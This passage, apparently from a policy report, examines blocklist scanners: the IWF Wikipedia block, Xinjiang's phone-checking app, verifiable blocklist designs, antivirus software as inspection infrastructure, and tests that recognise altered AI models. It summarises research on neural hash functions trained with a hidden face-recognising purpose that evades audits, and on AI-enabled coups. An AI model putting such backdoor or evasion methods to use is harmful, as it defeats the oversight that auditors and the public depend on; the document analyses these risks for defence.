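In December 2008 the IWF added the Wikipedia article on *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the German rock band Scorpions, to its list of web addresses. The article showed the album's original cover, a photograph of a naked girl. Most large British internet providers used the list, so their customers lost the text of the article as well as the picture. The providers also sent their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few filtering machines. This made thousands of people appear to share a few internet addresses, and many could no longer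 edit the encyclopedia without an account. The IWF removed the page after four days. It still considered the picture potentially illegal, but noted that it had been widely available for decades.

The IWF had applied its usual test, and the picture was arguably within its remit. But it had not foreseen the effect of blocking a page on one of the world's most popular websites. People noticed quickly because the site was so popular. Some providers had shown their customers an ordinary "page not found" error, which everyone would probably have believed on an obscure site.

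Australia's secret list of banned web addresses became public only through a leak. In March 2009 WikiLeaks published what it said was the list, which included the website of a Queensland dentist. The minister responsible explained that criminals had once hacked the site. The original entry may have been justified, but nobody seems to have removed it after the dentist got the site back.

A blocking system can also be put to a new use while its original list stays the same. In 2011 the High Court in London ordered BT, Britain's largest internet provider, to block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. BT was to use the technology it had installed to block the IWF's list. Film studios wanted the block, and the IWF had no part in it. The court knew BT already had the means to do it.

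### The phone checks in Xinjiang

The best-documented case of a government checking files on people's phones against a list comes from Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live. Starting in 2017, the Chinese government detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims there. Police in Urumqi, the regional capital, forced residents to install an app called Jingwang Weishi. The Open Technology Fund, an American organisation, analysed the app in 2018 and found that it collected the phone's identifying numbers, compared the files on the phone with a list of file fingerprints, and automatically reported any match to the authorities.

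Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) examines the list itself, which came from a police database leaked to The Intercept in 2019. As of March 2018 it had about 50,000 entries, which the police labelled "violent and terrorist". Each entry gave a file's name, size, type and MD5 hash. MD5 is an old cryptographic hash that almost never matches different files by accident, so nearly everything wrong with the app's results came from the list.

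Some entries were videos of beheadings and torture by Islamic State or Mexican drug cartels. Others were readings from the Quran, wedding songs, broadcasts by the American-funded Radio Free Asia, and a documentary about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The list also included two episodes of a popular Chinese travel show that mentioned the war in Syria.

The database also contained what appear to be the app's search results. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, the app ran nearly 11 million searches on 1.2 million phones in a city of 3.5 million people. It found just over 1,000 of the listed files, on about 1,400 phones, or roughly one phone in 860. About 98% of the listed files never turned up.

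Human Rights Watch sorted the matched files by their names and the labels the police gave them. It also counted how many of the flagged phones held each type. A phone could hold several types, so the second column adds up to more than 100%.

| Type of file | Share of the 1,000 or so matched files | Share of the 1,400 or so flagged phones |
|---|---|---|
| Common religious material | 57% | 12% |
| Violent or gruesome | Nearly 9% | Nearly 42% |
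| Calls for violence | 4% | 4% |
| Openly political | Not given | 6% |
| Not identifiable | 28% | 48% |

The two columns give quite different impressions. People usually quote the 57%, which is a share of the files that matched, not of the whole list or of the people who had them. A full set of Quran readings has at least 114 files, one for each chapter, so a few devout people could account for many of the religious matches. A small number of violent clips, meanwhile, had spread to hundreds of phones, though having a gruesome video doesn't make somebody a terrorist. The app still flagged about 170 phones (12% of 1,400) for ordinary religious material, and there may have been more among the files that Human Rights Watch couldn't identify.

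About 10% of the more than 2,000 people on a leaked list of detainees at a camp in Aksu, another part of Xinjiang, were there because they or a relative had downloaded or shared such files. One former detainee described a 60-year-old cellmate who had sent his daughter a recording of a religious teaching, which she passed to a friend. He was sentenced to six years and she to three. Nobody has shown that the app led the police to these people, but the authorities were punishing people over the kind of files it was built to find.

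The list kept growing. In 2019 *The New York Times* extracted a version with 73,314 entries from a second app, which border police installed on travellers' phones. By Human Rights Watch's count, the police had added more than 21,000 files in about a year. Only 29 files from the earlier list were missing from the later one.

Xinjiang's police built their tool for political control and used it for that, so the case is weak evidence that a British or European child-protection scanner would be turned to the same purpose. It is much better evidence of what happens when the police write the list themselves, nobody outside can read it, and the courts don't protect the people it flags. Green Dam, the earlier Chinese filter, is a closer precedent for the feared change of purpose because its official target was pornography.

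### Proving where the entries came from

Apple planned to use a fingerprint only if child-safety organisations under at least two governments had supplied it. If each organisation had a 20% chance of giving in when pressed to add a particular picture, and they decided independently, the chance that two organisations would both give in would be 4%. With ten organisations under ten governments, the chance that at least two would give in would be about 62%. Apple's rule would have become weaker as more countries joined, unless Apple had also raised the number that had to agree. Requiring six of the ten would cut the chance to about 0.6%, but it would keep many real abuse images off the list, because few organisations would have seen them.

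The decisions might not be independent, either. Two allied governments might both want to find the same leaked document, and each could press its own organisation to list it. Apple replied, as quoted by 9to5Mac, that somebody would also have had to coerce its human reviewers into reporting the planted picture. A scanner that blocks pictures without reporting them lacks that protection because it has no reviewers.

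Users would have had to trust Apple or its auditors to apply the two-government rule. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed three kinds of proof that the public could check without seeing the list:

- Outside groups have approved the list. The proof uses a *threshold signature*, a digital signature that is valid only if enough of the groups take part in making it.
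- A particular lawful picture is not on the list.
- Users will eventually receive notice if the system has wrongly matched one of their pictures.

The second proof could reassure people about a famous picture, such as the photograph of a man facing a line of tanks near Tiananmen Square. It is less useful for pictures that hardly anyone has seen. Teague and Cohney object that such proofs "only work if you know what you're looking for". They cite leaked documents and images about alleged war crimes by Australian soldiers in Afghanistan. In 2019 Australian police raided the public broadcaster, the ABC, which had reported on the leak. If an agency had added the leaked images to a scanner's list to find the source, the public could not have asked for proof that they were absent, because it didn't know they existed. The source could have asked, but only by admitting to having the images.

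Teague and Cohney also point out that perceptual hashes make it harder to prove that a scanner will ignore a particular photograph. Its operator would have to prove that nothing close to the photograph's fingerprint is on the list, not just that the fingerprint itself is absent.

*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Google researchers, proposes a stricter design that blocks or warns but never reports. It uses cryptographic hashes instead of perceptual ones. Each curator signs its own entries, and the phone ignores any entry without a valid signature. The operator adds a fingerprint of the whole list to a public record that it can extend but not rewrite, so phones can confirm that they all have the same list. An auditor with special access can rebuild the list as it stood on any date. A list of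 a million entries would take up about 98 megabytes.

Someone whose file was wrongly blocked could take the signed entry to a journalist or a judge, who could verify which curator was responsible. But complaining reveals that the person had the file. This hardly matters if the file is a mislabelled holiday video, but it could be dangerous if it is a banned religious recording.

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge the other limits of their design. It can't stop a curator from signing a harmless item, and it assumes that complaints lead to corrections. They also warn that a government could compel enforcement on everyone's device. A signature identifies who added a file, which helps only where somebody can hold that person to account. The police in Xinjiang could easily have signed all 50,000 entries. Scheffler and colleagues likewise accept that technology alone can't fully settle whether people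 should trust a list.

### A matcher with a hidden purpose

Even if the list looks legitimate, the software that computes the fingerprints can be built to detect things that are not on it. Many modern perceptual hash functions are neural networks, and whoever trains one can add a hidden second task. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, trained networks to recognise copies of listed images and, secretly, one person's face.

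An ordinary network of this kind assigns unrelated fingerprints to two different photographs of the same person, since neither is a copy of the other. The researchers' network assigned similar fingerprints to photographs of the chosen person and handled photographs of everybody else normally. To find that person, somebody would then need only one entry on the list with a fingerprint in the same range. Using photographs of dogs in place of abuse images, the researchers showed that this entry could be a slightly altered version of a picture that belonged on the list anyway. A curator who opened the file would see an illegal picture and have every reason to approve it.

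They trained ten such networks, each for a different person, and compared them with ten honest ones. These are the median results:

| | Honest network | Network with a hidden target |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the target that it flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| Altered copies of listed images that it found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Innocent pictures flagged per million | 2,873 | 2,774 |

The last two rows show why the hidden purpose would be hard to notice. The dishonest networks did their official job as well as the honest ones and raised no more false alarms. They also recognised almost nobody except the target, so a test with random faces would have found nothing odd. Jain and colleagues don't claim the trick is undetectable. An auditor with photographs of the target could expose it easily, but would first have to guess who the target was.

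The attacker needs at least 50 or so photographs of the target for the attack to work well. The attacker also has to supply the hash function and see the pictures that the scanner flags, so a scanner that reports nothing would not reveal where the target was. Apple's plan would also have been poorly suited to the attack, because its reviewers would have seen ordinary snapshots and rejected them. The danger is greatest if a government both supplies the matching software and receives the matches directly.

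Proofs about the list would not reveal this, because every entry on it is genuine. A better safeguard is a function with no trained parts. A standard cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 follows a short published formula, which leaves no room for hidden face recognition. A scanner could therefore avoid the problem if it recognised only exact copies of banned AI models, but not if it used a trained classifier to recognise altered ones.

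### Banning the models that rivals use

Whoever controls a list of banned AI models could also use it to take a useful model away from political or commercial rivals while keeping an equally good one. In the 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that exclusive access to very capable AI could help a small group seize power. They were not writing about scanners, but a scanner could help create that kind of exclusive access.

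The controller might not have to break any rules. Suppose a government bans all downloadable models above a certain ability because they could help criminals break into computers. Its own agencies and a few licensed companies continue to use closed models of the same ability, which run in guarded data centres and never appear on the list. Even if every entry were defensible, newspapers, opposition parties, universities and small companies could use capable AI only with permission from the government or those companies.

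For this to work, several things have to be true:

- The scanner runs on almost every computer that can run the banned models, not only on phones. A law could start with phones and leave the rest to ministers, as Lord Nash's amendment 239A would have done.
- It recognises altered copies, and most owners can't remove it.
- One group controls both the entries and the software updates that deliver them.
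- The rivals can't get an equally good model elsewhere, for example by renting computers abroad.

The last condition makes the scheme a poor weapon against a foreign power, which has its own computers and models. It would be more effective against people inside the country, who are the people a government most needs to control to stay in office unlawfully. A ban lasting a few weeks around an election might be enough.

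Governments can already press hosting companies to remove a model, and a scanner would extend that power to copies people have already downloaded. Those copies are the reason to want a scanner, but they would also let a newspaper keep working if the government misused its power over the hosts. Any scanner that can remove the dangerous copies can also remove the others.

Some safeguards would make abuse harder, each at a price:

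| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every entry, with reasons | Banning a rival's model in secret | Owners learn which copies to hide or alter |
| Require several independent bodies to sign each entry | One office acting alone | A few bodies can hold up a justified ban |
| Wait for a court to review each entry | A sudden ban before an election | A dangerous model stays in use meanwhile |
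| Let entries expire unless somebody renews them | A list that only grows | A dangerous model may become available again through neglect |
| Apply the ban to the government and licensed companies, with outside inspection | Keeping what others must give up | Inspectors need access to secret facilities |
| Let owners remove the scanner | Using it against them at all | The ban depends on their cooperation |

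Publication is the easiest of these safeguards to adopt. Requiring signatures from several bodies would probably add the most protection, provided that the governing party doesn't appoint them all. A dangerous model might do a lot of damage in a month, so an emergency exception to the waiting period would be hard to refuse, but somebody planning to abuse the list would use that exception.

All but the last of the safeguards also depend on software that enforces them. A phone or computer can reject any entry without enough signatures, but whoever controls its operating system can remove that requirement with an update. Antivirus firms already use routine updates to change what their customers' computers block, usually with little scrutiny. Thomas and colleagues suggest adding a public record of every version of the software to their design, which would let outside experts spot the removal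 and go to court or the newspapers. If the government also controlled the courts and newspapers, as it does in Xinjiang, the experts could still prove from the record that the rules had changed, but that would not restore the old ones.

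## Antivirus software as a scanner already installed

Antivirus software already compares the files on a personal computer with a list that its maker can change every day. Windows includes one such program, Microsoft Defender, and many people and employers install a rival product instead. A government that wanted to find banned AI models on personal computers might therefore be able to have them added to an existing list instead of requiring a new scanner.

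### How antivirus software works

The list is mostly *signatures*, rules for recognising particular malicious files. A signature can be as simple as a cryptographic hash or a telltale string of characters. Some also contain small programs, according to Patrick Wardle, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency (NSA) who reverse-engineered the Russian company Kaspersky's Mac software. In Objective-See's *All Your Docs Are Belong To Us*, he describes how the software opened and read an ordinary text document after he changed it. Antivirus software normally does this because documents can carry malicious code.

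Signatures miss malware that nobody has catalogued, so antivirus firms also write *behavioural rules*, which describe suspicious activity. A program that suddenly encrypts every document on a disk, for example, is probably ransomware. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how Falcon, the American company's product for businesses, uses such rules. Falcon records activity on each computer, such as programs starting and files changing, and compares it with rules that CrowdStrike sends over the internet. Engineers can add a rule without changing Falcon's code. Falcon also runs trained models on the computer itself.

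To see all this activity, antivirus software has usually run partly in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and hardware. Code in the kernel can stop a program from starting or a file from reaching the disk. It can also load before most malware can run. The security firm Sophos has five kernel components on Windows: one that starts early, two that intercept file and program activity, and two that intercept network traffic.

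When the software finds something suspicious, it can delete the file, lock it away or send a copy to the maker for analysis. Together, these functions cover nearly everything that an inspection mandate would need:

| What a mandate would need | What antivirus software already has |
|---|---|
| Access to files across the device | Kernel access and routine scanning |
| A list that somebody can change remotely | Signature updates, often daily |
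| A way to detect activities as well as files | Behavioural rules |
| The power to block | Deletion, quarantine and stopping programs |
| A way to report | Alerts and file uploads to the maker |
| Protection against the owner | Little, because owners can usually remove it |

Adding a model to the list would be an ordinary update. The SHA-256 hash of a weights file is 32 bytes, whatever the file's size, and would match only exact copies. The software could hash only files of the same size as the weights file. Hashing 13 gigabytes should take under a minute on most recent computers. Some products skip very large files to save time, so their makers might have to change that setting. Security software already looks for cryptocurrency mining, so behavioural rules could be a starting point for detecting training.

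### Classified files on a home computer

The best-known dispute over what an antivirus company can take from its customers' computers is about Kaspersky. American newspapers, the company and the US government have given different accounts of it.

On 5 October 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers working for the Russian government appeared to have used Kaspersky's software to identify classified files on an NSA worker's computer. The worker, whom the newspaper described as a contractor, had taken the material home. The newspaper dated the theft to 2015.

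Five days later the *New York Times* reported that Israeli intelligence had discovered the operation by hacking into Kaspersky's network. The Israelis had watched Russian hackers search computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programmes, according to the Benton Institute's *How Israel Caught Russian Hackers Scouring the World for US Secrets*. Schneier on Security's *More on Kaspersky and the Stolen NSA Attack Tools* quotes a passage in which people briefed on the events said the Israelis gave the NSA screenshots as evidence. A reader's comment on that site quotes another press report that American agencies had run controlled experiments to see whether the software would react to apparently classified material. The results persuaded officials that somebody was using it to find such material.

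Kaspersky's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* gives the company's version of events. It places them between September and November 2014, when Kaspersky was testing signatures for malware made by the Equation Group, a hacking team that former NSA employees have linked to the agency. The test signatures were silent, so customers saw no alert when one matched. Several matched files on a computer that seemed to be near Baltimore, and the software automatically uploaded the files it had flagged, including a compressed archive. The archive contained malware, what looked like its source code, and four Word documents with classification markings.

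An analyst reported the archive to the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered staff to delete it. The company says it kept only the malware files and found no sign that the information had left its network. It also says the computer's owner had installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office with a back door that somebody else could have used to steal the files.

Fortune's *Kaspersky Lab Admits It Obtained a Suspected NSA Hacking Code* (2017), a Reuters report, says that Kaspersky assumed this was the incident in the newspapers, although the dates differed. The company denied that its programs searched for phrases such as "top secret", but it found a 2015 signature that looked for the word "secret", among other clues, because a known piece of spyware contained that word. Kaspersky suggested that a spy watching its analysts' screens might have misunderstood the signature. This is possible,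 but there is no public evidence for it.

The NSA declined to comment on the company's review, and Senator Jeanne Shaheen asked the government to declassify what it knew. The public evidence supports some of the claims much better than others:

| Claim | Who made it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The software copied files with classification markings from an American's computer | The press and Kaspersky | The company admits it |
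| It did so because malware was in the same archive | Kaspersky | The company's summary of its own records |
| Kaspersky deleted the archive and passed it to nobody | Kaspersky | The company's word |
| Russian hackers used the software to search for secrets | Unnamed people quoted in the press | Descriptions of screenshots, but not the screenshots |
| Kaspersky knowingly helped them | The press raised the possibility | None |

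By Kaspersky's own account, its software took classified documents that were not malware from a customer without warning. Silent signatures can also produce many mistakes without customers noticing. Kaspersky says that a few of its tests produced many false positives, and the most active signature matched about 1.47 million times in September 2014 alone.

### Could a signature look for documents?

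Wardle tested whether somebody could use the software in the way the newspapers described. He added a top-secret marking to a copy of *Winnie-the-Pooh* and made Kaspersky's product flag it by changing a signature, without altering the program's code. He warned readers not to conclude that Kaspersky or any other company had done this. *Former NSA hacker reversed Kaspersky Lab antivirus to compose signatures*, in Security Affairs, quotes him asking whether an antivirus maker could do it if it wanted to, or if it was coerced or hacked.

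Kaspersky offered to let independent experts inspect its source code. That would not be enough, as Wardle's test shows, because the signatures are separate from the program and change far more often. Kaspersky's better answer is that one group of employees writes signatures and another reviews them, and that rival firms and researchers regularly analyze the published ones. An improper signature sent to every customer would probably be discovered. But Wardle points out that antivirus companies can send a signature to one region or even to particular customers, so outside researchers might never receive it. Apple's 2021 plan had a stronger safeguard, because every user would have received the same list.

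### The American bans

The Department of Homeland Security barred federal agencies from using Kaspersky products in September 2017, shortly before the newspaper reports appeared. The Federal Communications Commission put the company on a list of national security threats in 2022, according to Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS “Final Determination” Banning Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products*. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to anyone in the United States. New sales had to stop on 20 July, and updates for existing customers on 29 September.

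The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) gives three reasons for banning sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software in the United States. Kaspersky is subject to Russian law, and did not dispute that it must comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. Its software could find sensitive data on customers' computers and send it to Russia, using search indicators that the company can change daily. Someone could also use the software's access to install malware, or withhold updates from chosen customers to leave them open to attack.

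Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia could see only aggregated or anonymous data, and proposed changes to its American operations and technical safeguards. The department answered that Kaspersky's leaders could change its internal policies "at will", and that its licence agreement allowed the company to collect device identifiers and locations. The department also found that the proposed safeguards would not stop Kaspersky from deliberately withholding updates. The department's detailed response to the company is confidential.

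The public part of the decision relies on what Kaspersky could do, or what Russia could make it do, and includes no proven case of misuse. That is a defensible standard for national security, because misuse of a daily update would be hard to detect. Civil-liberties groups made essentially the same argument against Apple's scanner, which depended on the company's promise to refuse governments' demands. Courts and a free press give American customers more protection against their own government than Russian law offers, but an American antivirus company has much the same technical power.

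### What an update can do

Kaspersky's departure from the United States was another example of that power. In September 2024 its software began deleting itself from nearly a million American computers and installing UltraAV, an antivirus program owned by Pango Group, according to SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines*. Kaspersky had told customers earlier that month that they would move to UltraAV, but gave no warning on the day (Tom's Hardware, 2024). TechRadar's *US Kaspersky customers report replacement antivirus forcibly installed following ban* reports that users complained they had no chance to accept or decline. The company may have been trying to keep them protected after its updates stopped, but it replaced one program that had deep access to their computers with another that many of them had not chosen.

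Antivirus companies can also misuse the data their products collect. In February 2024 the FTC, the American consumer-protection regulator, accused the Czech company Avast of selling browsing histories it had gathered through its antivirus software and browser extensions. A subsidiary, Jumpshot, sold the data to more than 100 buyers between 2014 and 2020. The histories could reveal people's religious beliefs, health worries and political leanings. Avast said it had removed identifying information, but the FTC found that some feeds gave each browser a unique identifier and could list every website visited, with exact times. Under one contract, Jumpshot promised the advertising group Omnicom a feed covering half of Jumpshot's customers in six countries.

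Until October 2018, Avast did not mention the sales in its privacy policy and told users that it collected browsing data only to trace the source of infections, according to InfoLawGroup's *FTC Finalizes $16.5M Settlement with Avast Over Sales of Browsing Data*. Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million and to stop selling its products' browsing data for advertising. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled on the allegations. Avast had found a profitable second use for data it already collected, without being hacked or coerced.

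CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024 was an accident. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company sent out a routine update to Falcon's behavioural rules to gather data on possible new attack techniques. One new rule examined the 21st piece of information about an event, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st position, so Falcon had never tried to read it. Now it tried to read past the end of the list, and because this happened in the kernel, Windows itself crashed.

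CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected about 8.5 million computers in those 78 minutes, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was widespread because many of the computers ran critical services.

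Ordinary precautions would have limited the failure. CrowdStrike had tested the Falcon program thoroughly, including through Microsoft's certification scheme, but certification covered only the rules that existed at the time. An automatic checker passed the faulty rule because it was also built on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 pieces of information. CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

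A mandatory scanner could use staged releases too, though an urgent ban on a dangerous model would create pressure to skip them. If every Windows computer had to run the same scanner, a similar mistake could affect more than 100 times as many machines. Owners would also have less freedom to delay updates, because delay would be an easy way to avoid a new entry on the list.

### Moving security software out of the kernel

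After the outage, Microsoft began working with security companies on a way for their products to run outside the kernel, like ordinary applications. It gave selected companies a private preview in 2025 and released the system, the Windows endpoint security platform, on 17 November 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* explains that Windows now notifies a security product of relevant activity, such as a program starting or a file changing, and the product can block it. If a faulty product or rule causes problems during start-up, Windows has ways to recover.

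Bitdefender and Sophos planned to adopt the platform by the end of 2026, and most of the others on Microsoft's list, including CrowdStrike, planned to follow in the first half of 2027. Security software will not leave the kernel soon. CrowdStrike said it would use the platform to "augment" its kernel protection, not replace it.

The change should make crashes like the one in 2024 less likely, but it does little to limit inspection. A product outside the kernel can still monitor and block files, and its maker can still update its rules. The platform might make a mandate easier to carry out, since a government scanner's developer could use Microsoft's standard interface instead of writing kernel code. Microsoft would also have more control over what such software could see, which might help it resist a demand or make it the obvious target for pressure.

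### Whose side the scanner is on

Antivirus software is technically similar to a mandatory scanner, but device owners usually want it and can remove it. They can switch to another maker if they stop trusting the first, and they can normally restore a file that a rule wrongly blocks. A legal mandate would take away most of these choices. Switching products would not help, because every maker would have to include the same mandated rules.

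The difference is not absolute. Defender comes with Windows, so many people have never chosen an antivirus program, and employees often cannot remove the one on a work computer. Antivirus makers also flag software that some owners want. Kaspersky recorded 121 types of alert on the Baltimore computer that had nothing to do with the Equation Group, and it labelled about a third of them "not-a-virus". That third included adware, but also password-recovery tools that a security professional might have installed on purpose. An entry for a banned model would extend this practice, but the government would decide what was unwanted instead of the antivirus maker.

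Scanning also depends on the owner's cooperation. According to Kaspersky, the owner of the same computer must have switched off the antivirus, because the pirated copy of Office could not have run with it on, and this let in the back door. Someone who wanted to keep a banned model would have a similar reason to switch off a scanner that looked for it. If the scanner were part of their antivirus software, they would also lose their protection against malware. People who merely distrusted the government's list might switch it off too, and a rule enforced this way would leave more computers open to criminals.

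## Recognising a prohibited model on a device

A scanner cannot recognise a banned model by its cryptographic hash once somebody has changed the file, as people often do before using a model. Researchers have developed other tests, mostly for disputes between companies over copying, that can show whether one model was derived from another. In those disputes somebody has already named the suspect model, but a scanner would have to find it among everything on a disk.

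### Ordinary changes that break an exact match

A banned model with seven billion weights would take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, more than many home graphics cards can hold. People therefore *quantise* models, which means storing each weight less precisely. At 4 bits each, the same weights take up 3.5 gigabytes. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the software rounds almost every weight. The smaller model gives much the same answers, but the two files have no hash in common.

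Converting a model to another file format also changes the file's hash, even if every weight stays the same. Fine-tuning changes many of the weights slightly. *Merging* combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them, and hobbyists have software and leaderboards for it.

Most people who quantise or fine-tune models have lawful reasons. Sokhansanj describes researchers who used local models to remove patients' names from radiology reports, and lawyers who worry that a cloud provider's logs could expose their clients' secrets. Quantising lets them run models on affordable computers, and fine-tuning adapts the models to their work.

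A government could also list the popular quantised versions, since many people download one instead of making their own. Exact matching would then catch many casual users with almost no effort. It would miss anyone who had fine-tuned the model at home, because their file would be unique. The list would also need at least one entry for each public descendant, and a popular family such as Qwen has a huge number.

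### Comparing the weights

Rounding changes each weight only a little, so the overall pattern survives. A common way to compare two patterns is *cosine similarity*:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are one model's weights, and b₁, b₂ and so on are the other's. The result is 1 if the patterns are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For example, a tiny model might have the weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.06 and −0.44. Rounding them to one decimal place gives 0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.4, and the similarity between the two versions is 0.996. A different model with the weights −0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2 has a similarity of 0.09 to the original model.

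*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that uses this measure and three others. The tool samples weights at fixed positions so that it compares the same parts of each model. In one test, it read 149 megabytes of a 4.4-gigabyte quantised copy of the Mistral-7B model. The copy's similarity to the original was 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

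They then tested the tool on models whose makers had documented their origins. It identified the right parent for all 13 descendants and raised no false alarm in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. This is a good result, but the test was small. A tool that wrongly matched almost 3% of unrelated pairs could still get through 107 comparisons without a mistake. The tool found no match for a model whose makers had added layers, and it returned no verdict on a copy in a compressed format it could not unpack.

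*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) takes a more formal approach. Each layer of a model contains thousands of numbered units, and the random values set at the start of training influence what each unit ends up doing. There is therefore no reason for unit 5 in one model to resemble unit 5 in a model trained separately, but it almost certainly still resembles unit 5 in a fine-tuned copy. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks how closely the numbering agrees. With only 20 units, the chance of complete agreement by luck would be about 1 in 2.4 billion billion.

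The result is a *p-value*, the probability of agreement at least this strong if the models were independent. Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design. The p-values were negligible for all 69 related pairs, including one in which the descendant had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starting values, and the test correctly treated them as independent.

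Unlike a perceptual hash for images, this test has a guaranteed false-alarm rate, provided that the banned model's developer used ordinary training methods. A scanner that flagged only p-values below one in a trillion would wrongly link independent models about once in a trillion comparisons, which would remove most of the base-rate problem. However, the guarantee doesn't cover missed models, and this version of the test works only if both models have the same design. A second version can compare different designs and is harder to fool, but its p-values are based on experiments instead of a proof.

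### Comparing what models compute

Other methods run both models on the same text and compare their *activations*, the numbers they compute on the way to an answer. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on 56 models from seven families. All three recognised every related pair, but they also wrongly linked 71%, 98% and 100% of the unrelated pairs. Two methods that compare weights made no false links and found 92% and 94% of the related pairs.

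The activation methods probably failed because models trained on similar text compute similar things. Tang and colleagues found that similarity between seven unrelated models averaged 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, even after they corrected a statistical bias in the measure. Their own method, which tracks how activations change from layer to layer, made no mistakes on the 56 models.

The comparison may be a little unfair to the other three methods, because Tang and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5 for all of them. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced one of the three, reported similarities above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated ones. In Tang and colleagues' test of that method, unrelated models averaged 0.75. A higher cutoff would have helped, but a scanner's designer would have to choose it before knowing which models people had on their computers.

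A tester who cannot see inside a model can still compare its answers with those of a known model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave models the same random prompts and counted how often they chose the same next word or piece of a word. They concluded that a suspect model came from another only if it agreed with that model significantly more often than with a set of other models. Across more than 600 small models, 90–95% of the relationships they reported were real, and they found 80–90% of those that existed.

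A harder test gave much worse results. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 original models with 149 others by slightly misspelling prompts and measuring how the answers changed. The method did better than earlier ones that need no training, but it found only 40% of related models at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Test | What it needs | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs wrongly linked |
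|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | 69 of 69 | Depends on the chosen cutoff |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | A sample of both models' weights | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 |
| Tang and colleagues, own method | Running both models | 98 of 98 | 0 of 672 |
| Han and colleagues | 200 answers from each model | 40% | 1% |

The tests used different models, so the rows are not a ranking. The tests also covered mainly language models. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that methods designed for text models were much worse at identifying models that also handle images.

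### Small error rates and long lists

A scanner would compare every model on a computer with every entry on a list, while a company in a dispute compares only one suspect model with one original. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces a model to a fingerprint of eight numbers. At one cutoff, the method recognised 90% of related pairs of models and wrongly linked 4.44% of unrelated ones. If the errors were independent, a lawful model checked against a list of 100 banned models would have a 99% chance of matching at least one. He, Chen and colleagues say that accidental matches in large collections need further study.

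Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake a tool like theirs can make, so it gives no firm verdict when the evidence is unclear. They mention a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between a Huawei model and an Alibaba model. Huawei denied copying. People argued about the number for days before anyone showed that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. A person whose computer flagged a file would also need to know what score a model unrelated to the prohibited one would get.

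As with images, these methods are less reliable when people deliberately disguise what they have. Bin Adil and Aamir cite research that defeated fingerprints previously thought robust, and they do not claim that their own tool can resist extensive retraining. A study by He and colleagues found that targeted changes to a model could weaken their fingerprint, though stronger changes generally made the model worse.

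### Reading large files on every device

The size of model files is a smaller obstacle than it appears. Even an old hard disk can read 14 gigabytes in about a minute and a half, and a scanner could skip most files. The common model formats begin with a short description of the contents, which a scanner could read before sampling the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes about two minutes for a seven-billion-weight model, but it fetches the sample over the internet, which a scanner on the same computer would not need to do.

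At about 1.5 megabytes per model fingerprint, a list of 1,000 banned models would take up about 1.5 gigabytes on every device, compared with 32 kilobytes for a list of SHA-256 hashes. The scanner could instead send fingerprints of the device owner's models to a server for comparison, but the server's operator might then learn which lawful models people use.

Methods that run the model take far more time and computation. Han and colleagues collect 200 answers of up to 512 tokens each. At 50 tokens a second, that could take 34 minutes for each model on the computer and leave the graphics card little capacity for anything else during that time. Such tests make more sense for an online service whose weights the tester can't see.

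Disk encryption, such as Microsoft's BitLocker or Apple's FileVault, would not normally stop a scanner. It protects the data on a lost or stolen computer, but once the owner logs in, the operating system decrypts files as programs open them, so a scanner with sufficient access can read them too. The scanner could not read a file that the owner had encrypted separately and not unlocked. The computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the scanner could look for them in memory instead, but it would then need access to data that the owner's other programs were using.

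### Ancestry is not purpose

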